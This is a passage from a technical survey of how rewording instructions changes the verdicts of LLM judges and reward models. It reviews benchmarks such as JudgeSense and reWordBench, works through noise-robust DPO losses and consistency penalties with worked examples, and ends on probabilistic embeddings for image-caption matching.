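A judge that always answers YES under one instruction and NO under the other gets −1. A noisier judge that answers YES 70% of the time under one and 30% under the other gets 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16. Its shift in probability is 0.4 times as large, but the measured effect is only 0.4² = 0.16 times as large.

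For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Agreement among its coherence ratings fell to 0.560 across instructions and to 0.684 under repetition. But the measured effect of wording, which is the difference between these two figures, shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. A developer who looked only at that difference would wrongly conclude that the harness had made the judge more robust.

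### How large the effect is

Averaged over the judges with interpretable results, rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Judges | Average change in agreement | Loss clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | not established |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | not established |

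The formula gives a negative number whenever two instructions produce even slightly different probabilities, so showing that these losses differ from zero would mean little. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results.

The last column also depends on how independent the judges are. The 25 judges come from eight companies, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one company share training data and methods, so seven Qwen models provide less evidence than seven unrelated ones. If each judge counted as independent, all four losses would clear the threshold. When the analysis clusters judges by company, only coherence and factuality clear it. Preference narrowly misses, and relevance isn't close. Wording may still affect relevance judgments, because more than half of the individual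 relevance results are too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they show.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale. A shift from 3 to 4 counts as a disagreement, but a shift from a firm YES to a hesitant one does not. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest of the four tasks, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. The losses on the other tasks could also be small partly because two-way answers hide small shifts in judgment.

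Changing only the numbers on a rating scale can change a judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 scales, then converted the scores to a range from 0 to 100. Compared with a scale from 0 to 5, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points, which includes any noise from rerunning the judge. Scores moved most on the oddest scales. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most frequent score was 7.0, which converts to 80, while on the scale from 0 to 5 it was 5, which converts to 100. On one set of math problems, telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response cut the share of large shifts from 64.8% to 3.2%.

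The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of task. On coherence, the loss of agreement ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemini model only just met the 90% requirement, so noise may be masking part of its sensitivity. Within the Qwen3 family, size did not reliably predict the loss. On relevance, the 14-billion-parameter model lost less agreement than the 8-billion and 32-billion models. Most of the 25 judges are small or medium-sized and none is from OpenAI, so these averages may not hold for the largest models.

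### Whether the instructions meant the same thing

All these figures depend on the two instructions asking for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious flaws. Its 75 items were written into the code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in comparisons, so a judge that always chose "A" looked perfect. One factuality instruction reversed the meaning of YES and NO, so a judge that answered correctly both times appeared to contradict itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues also retracted the first version's conclusion that the task matters more than the judge, which was based on three judges made by one company.

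The new version fixes the reversed instruction, but nobody has independently checked that its 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent, though readers can inspect them. A check by language models found unanimous agreement, but the authors disregard it as circular because the models consulted the code that generated the pairs. The coherence instructions all ask for a rating from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent), and it is hard to see how "Rate the coherence of this text" and "Score this text's coherence" could call for different numbers. The factuality instructions are less clearly equivalent, since "Fact-check the statement below" might suggest a stricter standard than asking whether a statement is accurate. Non-equivalent instructions are therefore least likely to explain the effect for coherence, which is the largest.

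Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did ask people. Three annotators looked at each pair of reworded judging prompts and rated whether both required the same evaluation, giving an average of 76 out of 100. Ten annotators then judged responses themselves under the different wordings. The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

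| Who judged, and how | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Five language models, same prompt repeated | 0.89 |
| People, reworded prompts | 0.80 |
| Five language models, reworded prompts | 0.40 |
| Language models, same prompt repeated at a temperature of 0.7 | 0.39 |

The human figure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is comparable with the models' figures only if they are on the same scale. The paper also gives two different averages for the models under rewording, 0.40 in its main table and 0.24 in its text. Even so, rewording clearly made the judges much less reliable than repetition at a temperature near zero did. The last row shows that at a temperature of 0.7, which is common in practice, the noise from simply repeating the prompt disrupted the verdicts about as much as rewording it did.

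An average of 76 out of 100 leaves room for real differences in meaning. In one example from Subasic and colleagues, the original prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and the rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A technical account of how vaccines work could be understandable to a patient reader without being easy. A judge that answers YES to the first prompt and NO to the second may be responding to that difference, and the models' agreement on this question was only 0.31. Embedding similarity did not help identify such cases, because the prompts in the study had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 and higher similarity did not go with better agreement.

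Another way to control for noise is to repeat each judgment many times and compare the majority verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each combination of two judges, two prompts and 10 questions 20 times. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. A single unlucky run can't explain this, but the sample is tiny, and one of the prompts added step-by-step instructions, which may change how a judge reasons as well as the wording it is given.

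### Reworded rubrics

Rewording a user's request affects the scores for that request, but rewording one criterion in a reusable rubric could shift the results of an entire benchmark or training run, because the rubric is used for every score.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics from six methods, including their own. AgentEval derives criteria from a task description, and the other five methods derive them from people's preferences between responses. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each criterion and had DeepSeek-V3 score 500 pairs of responses under every paraphrase. They calculated the rank correlation between the results, which is 1 if two paraphrases put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a separate test, they ran the judge five times with an unchanged rubric and counted how often the five verdicts on a pair were not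 unanimous.

| Source of the rubric | Rank correlation between paraphrases | Pairs with a changed verdict on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.70 | 28.1% |
| PReMISE | 0.60 | 26.3% |
| CritiQ | 0.59 | 34.6% |
| AutoRule | 0.59 | 25.9% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.54 | 37.8% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.37 | 13.9% |

Even the highest of these correlations is modest for criteria that are supposed to mean the same thing. The correlations also depend on the data, ranging from 0.50 to 0.71 across four datasets for PReMISE's own rubrics. Unlike JudgeSense, this measure doesn't subtract the judge's noise, so wording accounts for only part of the shortfall from 1.

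Auto-Rubric had by far the most repeatable verdicts of the six methods but by far the lowest correlation between paraphrases. Repeated runs alone would have made it look the most reliable. One possible explanation for the low correlation is that its criteria are very narrow. On average, only 3% of them applied to a given prompt, so a small change in a criterion's wording may decide whether it applies at all. Auto-Rubric also matched human preferences slightly better than the other methods, at 68.7%, so accuracy did not guarantee stability under rewording, as was also the case in RMGAP.

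### The objection that rigid scoring is to blame

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier research came from how researchers scored the answers. A program that looks for an exact match would mark a correct answer wrong if the model gave it in an unexpected form. Different prompts lead to different forms of answer, so accuracy appears to depend on the prompt.

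The study tested seven language models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model instead judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also varied much less, and the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of math problems, where the conventional program already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same results. This is strong evidence for the objection that much of the variation comes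 from rigid scoring, because it shows that a program can be as stable as a language-model judge if it accepts every correct form.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this research studies the models that answer questions, while they study the judge. They argue that if a judge is meant to absorb the variation in other models' answers, someone has to measure how much variation the judge adds. This part of the reply is convincing, because Hua and colleagues varied the prompts for the answering models but not the wording of the judge's instructions. They also tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, and got nearly the same results, but two judges can agree under one wording of the instructions and still change their scores under another.

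The reply also argues that rigid scoring can't inflate the JudgeSense results, because judges must choose from a few permitted answers. This is less convincing, since JudgeSense counts any answer its program can't read as a disagreement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged relevance, 32.7% of its answers were unreadable under one instruction and 12.2% under the other, so much of its apparent sensitivity came from how it formatted its answers. JudgeSense excludes that result for this reason and because the judge agreed with itself too rarely. But rigid scoring can't explain the effect on coherence, the largest in the study, because no judge gave unreadable answers to more than 0.8% of the coherence prompts.

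Hua and colleagues also found some remaining sensitivity to wording. They had people check the model's answers to 300 questions, 50 from each benchmark, under all 12 prompts. These readers had no trouble with unusual formats. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, at least one rewording changed whether the model got the question right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, this happened for 48% of the questions.

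Their judge also had an easy task, because it could compare every answer with a correct one. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, agreement under rewording was 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from the evidence provided and 0.47 for judging whether it matches a known answer, but only 0.28 for judging the overall quality of open-ended responses. A reward model choosing between a plain explanation of vaccines and a story about castle guards is also judging open-ended quality, with no correct answer for comparison.

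## Treating wording as noise and training it away

If a reward model puts the castle story first under one wording and second under an equivalent one, the obvious remedy is to train the difference away. That remedy relies on an assumption. Given the intent $z$, the wording $u$ provides no further information about which response is better:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid u, z) = P(y \succ y' \mid z)$$

The assumption is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition of intent. But a developer sees $u$ and not $z$, so someone has to decide which texts share an intent. Training will build any mistake in that decision into the model.

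"Noise" here can mean wrong labels or varied wording. An annotator who wants a plain explanation may click on the technical reply by accident, so the request is fine but the label is wrong. Or a hundred users may ask for a plain explanation in a hundred different ways, all with correct labels. Asking more annotators about each pair helps with wrong labels but not with varied wording. Adding paraphrases helps with varied wording, but it also copies any wrong label onto more text.

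### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard model of label noise, in which every true preference has the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, of flipping. Let $L(w \succ l)$ be the ordinary loss when the label favors response $w$ over response $l$. Two losses allow for flips:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w \succ l) + \varepsilon\,L(l \succ w), \qquad L_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w \succ l) - \varepsilon\,L(l \succ w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

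The *conservative* loss, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Mitchell, is a form of label smoothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it replaces the label "A is better" with a 90% probability that A is better and a 10% probability that B is. Their own *robust* loss subtracts the term for "B is better" instead of adding it. Both losses were derived for direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model, but the same formulas work for reward models.

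Take reply A (plain, adult) at 2.0 and reply B (the castle story) at 0.5, with 10% flips:

| Loss | Label favors A (correct) | Label favors B (flipped) | Average with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.35 |
| Conservative | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Robust | 0.01 | 1.89 | 0.20 |

The robust loss is higher than the ordinary loss when the label is wrong. It cannot identify which labels are wrong, so it can correct only the average. That corrected average is 0.20, exactly what the ordinary loss would be if no label had flipped.

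The same correction shows up in the scores. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that when a response wins a share $q$ of the noisy comparisons, ordinary training learns a score gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If response A truly wins 82% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels lowers its share to 75% and shrinks the learned gap from 1.5 to 1.12. With unlimited data, the conservative loss would shrink the gap further, to 0.86, while the robust loss would restore it to 1.5.

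The conservative loss is still useful because most datasets contain each pair only once. On a single label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so one wrong click can push the model toward certainty. The conservative loss reaches its minimum at a gap of about 2.2 and then rises, while the robust loss has no minimum on a single label.

To test the losses, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on pairs of movie reviews, trained reward models on the result, and trained policies against those models to write positive reviews. The policies' true mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative one and 0.94 with the robust one, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The flips were random, which matches the assumption behind the losses. Even with random flips, the researchers' analysis implies that doing as well as with clean labels takes roughly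 $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, or 1.6 times as much at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%.

Random label noise does fairly little harm even without a correction, because the errors have no consistent direction and mostly cancel out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomized scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a common test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Randomizing half the labels lowered the score only to 75.7%.

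### When the disagreement is systematic

Disagreement about what a phrase means shifts the comparison results, and a robust loss can remove that shift as if it were label noise. With the earlier 60/40 split between the idiom and the literal meaning of "Explain it like I'm twelve", A wins 56% of comparisons, the same share as if everybody meant the idiom and 40% of the labels had flipped. A developer who set $\varepsilon$ to 0.4 would therefore get a gap of 1.5 in A's favor from the robust loss, the same gap as if nobody meant the phrase literally.

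Developers usually set one rate for the whole dataset, which causes a different error. If the four wordings are equally common and all the disagreement concerns "like I'm twelve", the average rate is 10%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robust loss raises the gap under "Use plain language" from the correct 1.5 to 2.16. Under "like I'm twelve", it produces a gap of 0.32, which suits neither group.

Disagreement is likely to be uneven in real data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more of it. They ran a program that flags suspicious labels on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong. If the highest figure were a rate of random flips, a developer would need about 500 times as much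 data as with clean labels. Researchers train usable reward models on that dataset, so random flipping probably describes it poorly.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested what happens when flips depend on the example. They used a rule based on features of the responses, such as length, to decide which labels to flip, and then trained a small language model with several versions of DPO. Their own version estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs, where guessing would score 50%:

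| Loss | No added flips | 40% flipped by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% |
| Conservative | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| Robust | 70.1% | 47.7% |
| Separate flip probability for each pair | 73.1% | 70.8% |

So performance fell to about chance for the loss functions with a single flip rate. The last row is less conclusive, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the kind of rule that their method can learn. The method also can't identify a second intent. An observed win rate of 56% fits a true rate of 82% with 40% of labels wrong and a true rate of 56% with no labels wrong equally well, and more comparisons of the same two replies wouldn't distinguish them.

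Later methods also drop the assumption that labels are flipped at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorts pairs into correct, flipped and tied, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) trims the training signal to limit the damage from an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Neither has a category for pairs on which two groups of people disagree and both are right. *PLC-DPO* might well class A and B as tied, although hardly anyone is indifferent between them.

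To separate mistakes from differing wishes, a developer needs to know something about the annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, this recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. For "like I'm twelve", the relevant background is whether the annotator had a real child in mind, and few datasets record anything like that.

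### Augmentation and consistency penalties

When the labels are right and only the phrasing varies, the developer can show the model more phrasings. *Augmentation* adds each paraphrase to the training data with the original's label. A *consistency penalty* instead raises the training loss when the model scores two versions differently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes both, along with *contrastive* training, which moves the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning closer together. Contrastive training addresses a known weakness of language models, which by default group prompts by shared words more than by shared meaning.

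Augmentation and the penalty are more alike than they look. Let $s$ be the human score, $r$ and $r'$ the model's scores for the original and the paraphrase, and $m$ the average of $r$ and $r'$. The squared-error loss for augmentation is then

$$(r-s)^2 + (r'-s)^2 = 2\,(m-s)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r-r')^2$$

Augmentation therefore already includes a mild consistency penalty. An explicit penalty lets the developer choose its strength and doesn't require a label for the paraphrase.

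A strong penalty can also favor scores that are consistent but wrong. Suppose the human score is 4 and the model gives 4 to the original and 2 to the paraphrase. Under augmentation, which adds the squared errors on both wordings, the loss is 4. Under a penalty with a weight of 10, the loss is the squared error on the original plus 10 times the squared difference between the two scores, or 40. If the model can't get both right, it can give both a 3, which reduces the loss to 2 under augmentation and 1 under the penalty. The loss under the penalty falls by 39 even though the original's score has become less accurate.

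Some methods choose the shared training target for a set of paraphrases more carefully. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains language models toward the majority answer across several phrasings, and reports that the gains carry over to prompt formats not used in training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains safety classifiers to treat paraphrases alike, replaces the average score with a more conservative target that accounts for skew.

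For preference models, a penalty on score differences between wordings is also stricter than equivalence requires, because it applies even when a rewording shifts every response's score by the same amount and so changes no ranking. A penalty on changes in the gap between two responses' scores would not apply to such shifts.

### The reWordBench experiments

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest test of a consistency penalty on reward models. The paper alters RewardBench's inputs with 28 transformations that should leave the ranking of two responses unchanged. Some use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Others imitate everyday noise with typos, paraphrases by a language model, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A third type targets particular subjects, for example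 by renaming the variables in a program.

All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the wrong one always has it under a heading. Swapping these formats could cut a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that some models had learned to score boxed answers higher.

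Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models on the same human scores, one in the standard way, one with augmentation and one with a penalty. A language model paraphrased every response $y$ as $\tilde{y}$, and the penalized model minimized

$$\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The results below are accuracies in percent and drops in percentage points. "Chat Hard" contains conversations whose responses differ subtly, and "Reasoning" contains math and code.

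| Test set | Training | Overall drop | Original inputs | Transformed inputs | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | standard | 15.3 | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| | augmentation | 12.2 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| | penalty | 7.9 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | standard | 16.6 | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| | augmentation | 12.9 | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
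| | penalty | 8.7 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | standard | 9.2 | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| | augmentation | 7.2 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| | penalty | 5.8 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | standard | 20.7 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| | augmentation | 18.2 | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| | penalty | 15.8 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The penalty produced the smallest overall drop on every test set, but a drop can shrink because a model gets worse on the original inputs. On Chat, the penalty reduced the drop by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better accuracy on transformed inputs and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the penalized model was less accurate than the standard one on both kinds of input, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data had no safety examples. They also argue that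 accuracy on the original RewardBench partly reflects overfitting, and the boxed answers support this. But overfitting to the original inputs can't explain why the penalized model was also less accurate on transformed Safety inputs.

The most surprising result, shown in the last column, is that training on paraphrases alone made the model more robust to typos, stray quotation marks and other changes it had never seen. On Chat Hard, the drop from these other changes nearly halved, while the drop from paraphrases hardly changed. One likely reason is that the test paraphrases reworded both the prompt and the response, while the training paraphrases reworded only the response. The penalty may have made scores more stable in general without teaching the model much about which requests mean the same thing.

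The penalized model was also better at selecting responses. Wu and colleagues used the penalized and standard models for best-of-64 sampling, and in another experiment they fine-tuned a language model on responses chosen this way. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the penalized model's results in up to 59% of cases. Among responses of nearly equal length, the penalized model won 58% and 57% of the time in two best-of-64 tests and 52% after fine-tuning. Each of these length-matched comparisons used only 100 to 250 cases, so the 52% could easily be chance. Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, so any quirks in how it treats text as equivalent could have affected both training and evaluation.

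Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that they also tried paraphrasing prompts, which did worse in preliminary experiments. Their main results are therefore evidence about rewording *responses* rather than requests. Rewording responses isn't always harmless either. If a paraphrase of reply A changed "germ" to "pathogen", a user who asked for plain language would have good reason to score it lower.

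### Becoming invariant by ignoring the request

Wu and colleagues don't explain why paraphrased prompts did worse. A possible reason is that a model can avoid the penalty on prompts by ignoring them. Its scores then stay the same when the prompt changes, so the penalty is always zero.

The ordinary loss does little to prevent this. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that each pair of responses in a preference dataset typically appears with a single prompt, so a model can learn which response won from the responses alone. For a strong reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, they replaced the prompts in its training data with others from the same data. The reward gaps between the responses stayed centered on their original values, even though the responses no longer matched their prompts.

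Mao and colleagues split the reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{related}}(x,y) + r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

Since training uses only gaps, they split the gap $\Delta r$ between two responses in the same way. The prompt-free gap is the number that makes the two responses even on average, once it has been subtracted from the gap under each prompt:

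$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ from the Bradley–Terry model. The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce these responses. It falls steadily as $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a binary search finds $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ without training another model.

Suppose a reward model scores reply A, an explanation for laypeople, 3 points above the technical reply C under "Use plain language" and 1 point below it under "Write for immunologists". If the two prompts are weighted equally, the prompt-free gap is the average of the two gaps, 1 point, and the request adds or subtracts 2. If A instead led by 3 points under the first prompt and 2.6 under the second, the prompt-free gap would be 2.8 and the request would add or subtract only 0.2. Immunologists would then get the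 explanation for laypeople, because A would score higher under both prompts.

The method first trains the model on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and returns the others to the pool for later. The model can already rank pairs with a large gap without the request, so more training on them would mostly strengthen its tendency to ignore the request.

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the longer response was preferred 80% of the time. Their method raised a small model's average on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. In another experiment, which is closer to the problem of wording, they copied half of the examples, added an instruction to each copy asking for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the label to match. The same two responses then appeared with opposite labels, and only the added instruction distinguished the two cases. Ordinary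 training on this mixture scored 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original examples alone. The new method recovered most of the loss, scoring 51.6%.

With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs and a larger model, the average RewardBench score rose from 72% to 82%, while another method designed to improve generalization reached 77%. These gains are large, but RewardBench measures accuracy without swapping prompts, so they are only indirect evidence that the model's rewards depend more on the request. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may not split into a simple sum. Some of the prompt-free reward is also legitimate, since correct spelling is better than incorrect spelling under almost any request.

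*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) pursues the same goal more directly, with a training term that favors responses fitting the intention behind the prompt.

### How a penalty merges two intents

A model can also read the request and still lose a distinction that matters. Suppose that 90% of the training examples ask for "plain language" and 10% ask for an explanation "for a twelve-year-old", this time for a real child. The correct gap between A and B is 1.5 under the first wording and −1.5 under the second. Somebody has wrongly listed the two as paraphrases. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the learned gaps and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, a simple version of training minimizes

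$$0.9\,(g_1-1.5)^2 + 0.1\,(g_2+1.5)^2 + \alpha\,(g_1-g_2)^2$$

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Gap under "plain language" | Gap under "for a twelve-year-old" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.47 | −1.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a weight of 1 or more, the twelve-year-old gets the adult explanation. The majority is hardly affected, because the gap under "plain language" never falls below 1.2, so average accuracy would still look fine.

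A few false paraphrases are enough to do this. If only 1% of the examples pair the two wordings and the rest pair true equivalents, a penalty weight of 10 has the same effect as a weight of 0.1 in the table, and the preference for the castle story almost disappears. At 1.4%, roughly the error rate that the manual check of RMGAP by Zhou and Li could have missed, the gap becomes 0.14 in favor of A. A real network shares its weights among many wordings, so the exact thresholds would differ, but the preference for the rarer intent would still disappear first.

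### Testing invariance and sensitivity together

A consistency score can't detect this failure, because merging the two intents makes the model more consistent. To detect it, each test item needs two equivalent wordings, a third wording with a different intent, and two responses whose correct ranking reverses under the third wording. For example, A should beat B under "Use plain language" and "Explain it simply", but B should beat A under "Explain it for a twelve-year-old". A model passes an item only if it ranks the responses correctly under all three wordings. Random guessing would pass an item one time in eight, and a model that ignores the request would never pass.

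Tests should hold the responses fixed and compare the score gaps between them as well as the scores themselves. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) held responses fixed by changing only a demographic attribute in the prompt and rescoring the same response. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate scalar model in RMGAP, gave systematically higher scores under "white" and "male" prompts. A constant bonus has no effect on a training method that compares responses only within one prompt. But the model also gave higher scores to responses written for the prompt it was scoring, which does affect training because it rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender. The same tendency would be desirable if the prompts differed in the reader's age and the user had asked for an explanation suited to that age.

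The third wording should also be close to the first two. The merged model above could still rank the technical reply first under "Write for immunologists", so a test with only that contrast would give it a perfect sensitivity score.

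## Representing a wording as a distribution in embedding space

A text's *embedding* is a vector that represents it as a point in a space. Training moves texts that call for similar things close together, so "Explain it simply" and "Use plain language" should end up near each other.

A single point in embedding space is enough to represent a text with one meaning. The ambiguous request "Explain it like I'm twelve" belongs near both requests for simple adult explanations and requests for children's stories, but no point is close to both if the two are far apart. Training can place it between them, but a request for something intermediate, such as an explanation for a seventeen-year-old, belongs there too. The point alone therefore can't distinguish an ambiguous request from an intermediate one.

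A *probabilistic embedding* replaces the point with a probability distribution. The distribution is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean gives its center and whose variance gives its width in each dimension. Researchers introduced such embeddings for single words in 2014. The methods described here were developed for matching images with captions, so most of the evidence comes from that task.

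### What image captions have in common with requests

A photo of a busy platform fits both the caption "People waiting to board a train in a train platform" and the caption "The metro train has pulled into a large station". In *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2021) use this example to argue that a model that outputs a single point for each photo or caption can't represent such one-to-many matches.

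The datasets make the problem worse because they label many matching images and captions as mismatches. Researchers call these wrong labels *false negatives*. COCO Captions, a standard dataset, has about 123,000 photos with five captions each, and every other combination is labeled a mismatch. Chun and colleagues show four baseball photos and their four captions. All 16 combinations are plausible, but the dataset marks 12 of them as mismatches. *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (Chun, 2023) cites an audit of the whole dataset, which found that 88.2% of the images that fit a caption, and 72.1% of the captions that fit an image, were labeled mismatches.

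False negatives give equivalent wordings conflicting labels. "A person on a snowboard jumping up in the air" and "A person on a snowboard flying in the air down the snow" mean nearly the same thing, so a good encoder puts them at almost the same point. But the captions belong to different photos, so the first photo is labeled a match for one and a non-match for the other.

### From a caption to a distribution

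The 2021 method, PCME, has one encoder for images and one for captions. Each encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every dimension. To score a pair, PCME draws $J$ points $v_j$ from the image's distribution and $J$ points $t_k$ from the caption's, and averages the probability of a match over all the combinations:

$$P(\text{match}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} s\big(-a\,\lVert v_j - t_k\rVert + b\big)$$

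Here $s$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ from the Bradley–Terry model, and training sets $a$ and $b$. The loss also has the same form as in Bradley–Terry training, with "match" or "mismatch" as the label. When the label is "match", the closest pairs of points have the most influence on training. A wide distribution can therefore have a low loss if some of its points are near the counterpart, so training tends to make the encoder assign a wide distribution to a caption that has several kinds of counterparts.

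Sampling is slow and only approximate. PCME++, which Chun introduced two years later, uses the expected squared distance between the two distributions instead, for which there is an exact formula. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_v-\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_v^2+\sigma_t^2$. The expected square of any random number is its squared mean plus its variance. Adding this up over the dimensions $k$ gives

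$$d = \lVert \mu_v-\mu_t\rVert^2 + \sum_k \big(\sigma_{v,k}^2+\sigma_{t,k}^2\big)$$

Suppose a caption has mean (1, 0) and variances 0.3 and 0.1, and a photo has mean (0.8, 0.6) and variances 0.1 and 0.1. The difference between the means contributes $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.4$ and the variances contribute 0.6, so the distance $d$ is 1.0. PCME++ converts this distance into a match probability of $s(-a\,d+b)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid function. With $a$ and $b$ both at their starting value of 5, the probability is 50%. If all the variances were zero, the distance would be 0.4 and the probability 95%.

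This is also how the encoder learns the variances. If such a pair is always labeled "match", smaller variances reduce the loss. If it is labeled "match" only half the time, the best prediction is a 50% probability of a match, and larger variances produce that prediction without pushing the centers apart.

The Wasserstein distance, a common alternative to the PCME++ distance, replaces the sum of the variances with the squared difference between the two standard deviations. This term is zero whenever the standard deviations are equal, however large they are, so the encoder has no reason to shrink them when a match is certain. Chun compared the two distances on artificial points, 30% of which had labels that varied at random. The average variance was 3.05 for these points and 1.68 for the others with the PCME++ distance, compared with 2.80 and 2.69 with the Wasserstein distance. On COCO, training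 with the Wasserstein distance failed almost completely.

Both methods also need a *regularizer*, an extra loss term that stops the variances from collapsing to zero. It is the divergence from a standard Gaussian, which for each dimension is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big)$$

This term grows without limit as $\sigma^2$ approaches zero. When Chun removed it, a measure of total width fell from 7.1 to 0.0002, so the embeddings were effectively points.

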